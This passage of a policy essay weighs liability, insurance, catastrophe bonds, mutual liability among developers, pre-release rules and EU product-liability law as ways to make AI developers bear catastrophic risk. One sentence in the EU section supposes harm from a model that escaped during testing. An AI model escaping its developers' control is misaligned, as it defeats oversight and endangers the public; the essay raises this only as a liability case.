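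This has an advantage over ordinary liability because near misses happen more often than catastrophes and leave the company able to pay. How well the plan works depends on the ratio of near misses to catastrophes. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With ten, they could cover harms up to ten times that loss. If the insurable limit is Trout's $20 billion, those maximums are $20 trillion and $200 billion. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, though AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) discusses how common near misses might be.

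Other industries had many near misses, such as Transocean's in the North Sea and the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse. A large bill for the North Sea incident might have made Transocean's executives share the lesson, but it would also have given them a reason to keep the incident quiet. No outsider had suffered much harm, so there might have been no one with grounds to sue.

American law would also make it hard to set punitive damages high enough, because the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary award will rarely be constitutional. If victims of a near miss had lost $1 million, a court could seldom add more than $9 million, even if the developer had risked causing $1 trillion in harm. Judges would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, a kind of estimate that nuclear insurers have struggled to make.

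### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Trout proposes that governments require the main developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. One specialist insurer, ideally owned by the developers, would provide the cover. Trout would not let a developer use its own captive insurer instead.

The premium alone would give developers little incentive to do the extra testing. If the insurer covered $20 billion of the $1 trillion disaster and priced the risk accurately, the testing would reduce the premium by $10 million a year. A rich developer without insurance already has that $20 billion at stake, so the policy would add nothing to its incentive. The insurer could achieve more by inspecting developers and refusing to cover those that failed the inspection. It would also have less reason than its customers to care which developer won the race.

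Nuclear power gives this some support, since American operators inspect one another's plants. But their institute had influence partly because the regulator could close a plant that ignored it. Insurance also depends on liability. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) criticize the draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. If developers rarely have to compensate victims, their insurers will rarely pay claims, and premiums won't reflect the harm.

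Ordinary insurers are withdrawing from AI risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. Requiring developers to carry insurance would therefore amount to a ban unless a new insurer covered them.

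Catastrophe bonds could raise money from investors instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how they would work:

1. Investors put money into a fund that holds it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays them each year, perhaps 10 to 14 percent of the amount in the fund.
3. An independent index rates the developer's safety practices, and a safer developer pays less.
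4. If a defined catastrophe happens, the fund pays for the damage and investors lose their money.

Five developers paying $10 million each could support between $350 million and $500 million of cover at first. That is at most 0.05 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. Even if the safest developer paid half as much as the riskiest, it would save only about $5 million a year.

The index would be the more valuable part. Insurance made gas stations safer because the age and material of a tank predicted leaks, and AI has no equally simple measure of risk. Customers and regulators might also use a good index to see which developers were careful. But a developer could learn to score well without becoming safer, as Transocean did when it collected safety bonuses for preventing minor injuries.

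### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman proposes that if one developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the others should pay the rest. American insurers already have a similar arrangement, in which state funds collect money from healthy insurers when one fails. The developer that caused the harm would normally have to spend everything it had first, so it would still have a reason to be careful.

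In the $1 trillion example, a developer with $200 billion available would leave its rivals to pay the other $800 billion. Halving the risk would save those rivals a combined $400 million a year, so they would have a strong reason to watch the company and share safety tools with it. Friedman proposes exempting them from antitrust law so that they could agree on common standards.

American nuclear operators share the cost of accidents and police one another, but they seem to police one another mostly because they fear that an accident at any plant would close them all. AI developers may have a similar fear. However, power companies in Ohio and Georgia don't compete for customers, whereas an AI developer that shares research with a rival could help that rival get ahead. Chemical companies also had a common reputation to protect, but Responsible Care, their industry's self-regulation program,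 didn't reduce their pollution.

Friedman's method of dividing the bill needs work. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from computing power, model size and revenue. All three mainly measure how much AI a company builds and sells. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same amount, so the formula would discourage building and selling AI more than it would discourage carelessness. A share of an $800 billion bill could also bankrupt a second developer, although the companies could set up a mutual insurer to prepare for smaller losses.

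### Rules before release

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal that liability was the best way to regulate AI, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. Now that they are appearing, Ramakrishnan concludes that developers need a legal duty to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, with independent experts checking the work.

The industrial evidence mostly supports rules of this kind. Offshore operators bought well-capping equipment once they couldn't drill without it, and tanker owners had to adopt double hulls. A rule works even if the company couldn't pay for a disaster, and managers have to follow it even if a disaster seems remote to them. But regulators have to know what to require and make companies do it. Japan's nuclear regulator did little about the tsunami forecast, and BP left hazards at Texas City unrepaired for years after promising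 to fix them.

Penalties also have to matter to the company. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's 2025 transparency law for frontier AI limits fines to $1 million, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value. The power to stop a release would be a much greater threat, because a delay costs the developer money whether or not a disaster happens.

Rules and liability can support each other. Courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, and liability gives a developer a reason to do more than the rules require. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, but would keep liability as a supplement.

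### What European law would cover

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue over AI. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and people harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Member states have to write the directive into their own laws by that date, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

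| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a home or other private property | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the data were for professional use |
| Damage to property used only for business | No |
| A company's lost income | No |
| Money that an AI agent loses in a bad transaction | No |

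According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses a customer's money.

The directive therefore covers some catastrophes much better than others. If a defective model helped cause a pandemic, families could claim for the deaths, provided they could link the virus to the model. If an AI agent shut down the banking system, most of the losses would be financial and fall outside the directive. The directive probably would not cover harm from a model that escaped during testing either, because the developer would not yet have put it on the market.

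The directive does make claims easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But a developer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when it released the product. That defense could matter a great deal for AI, because models often do things that even their developers didn't expect.

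Victims with other losses can still sue under national law, but they generally have to prove fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have given them access to evidence and let courts presume a causal link in some cases. It was meant to ensure that victims of AI "enjoy the same level of protection as persons harmed by other technologies", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. Members of the European Parliament are now divided over whether to revive AI liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Brando Benifei, a member who wants new legislation, discussed the gaps in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

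Damages under the directive repay victims' losses and no more, so a developer has the right incentive only if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose an AI-driven attack did €1 trillion of harm, of which victims could claim €200 billion for injury and damage to private property, with an even chance of winning. The developer would expect to pay €100 billion. Extra testing that halved a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of such an attack would be worth €500 million a year to society but only €50 million to the developer, even if it could afford to pay the damages in full.

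Doubling damages could make up for the cases that victims lose, but the directive gives courts no power to do so, and most EU countries don't award punitive damages. Weil's near-miss damages would be even harder to introduce, because a small injury would lead to a small payment however much harm the developer had risked causing.

For catastrophes, Europe relies more on its AI Act, which imposes duties on the most capable models before anyone is hurt. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must decide who oversees major risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks the work, and must give those people enough money, staff and computing power. BP had no comparable system for the last-minute changes at Macondo. The code makes it harder for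 people in the company to assume that someone else has considered the risk of a disaster, although it doesn't increase what a disaster would cost the developer.
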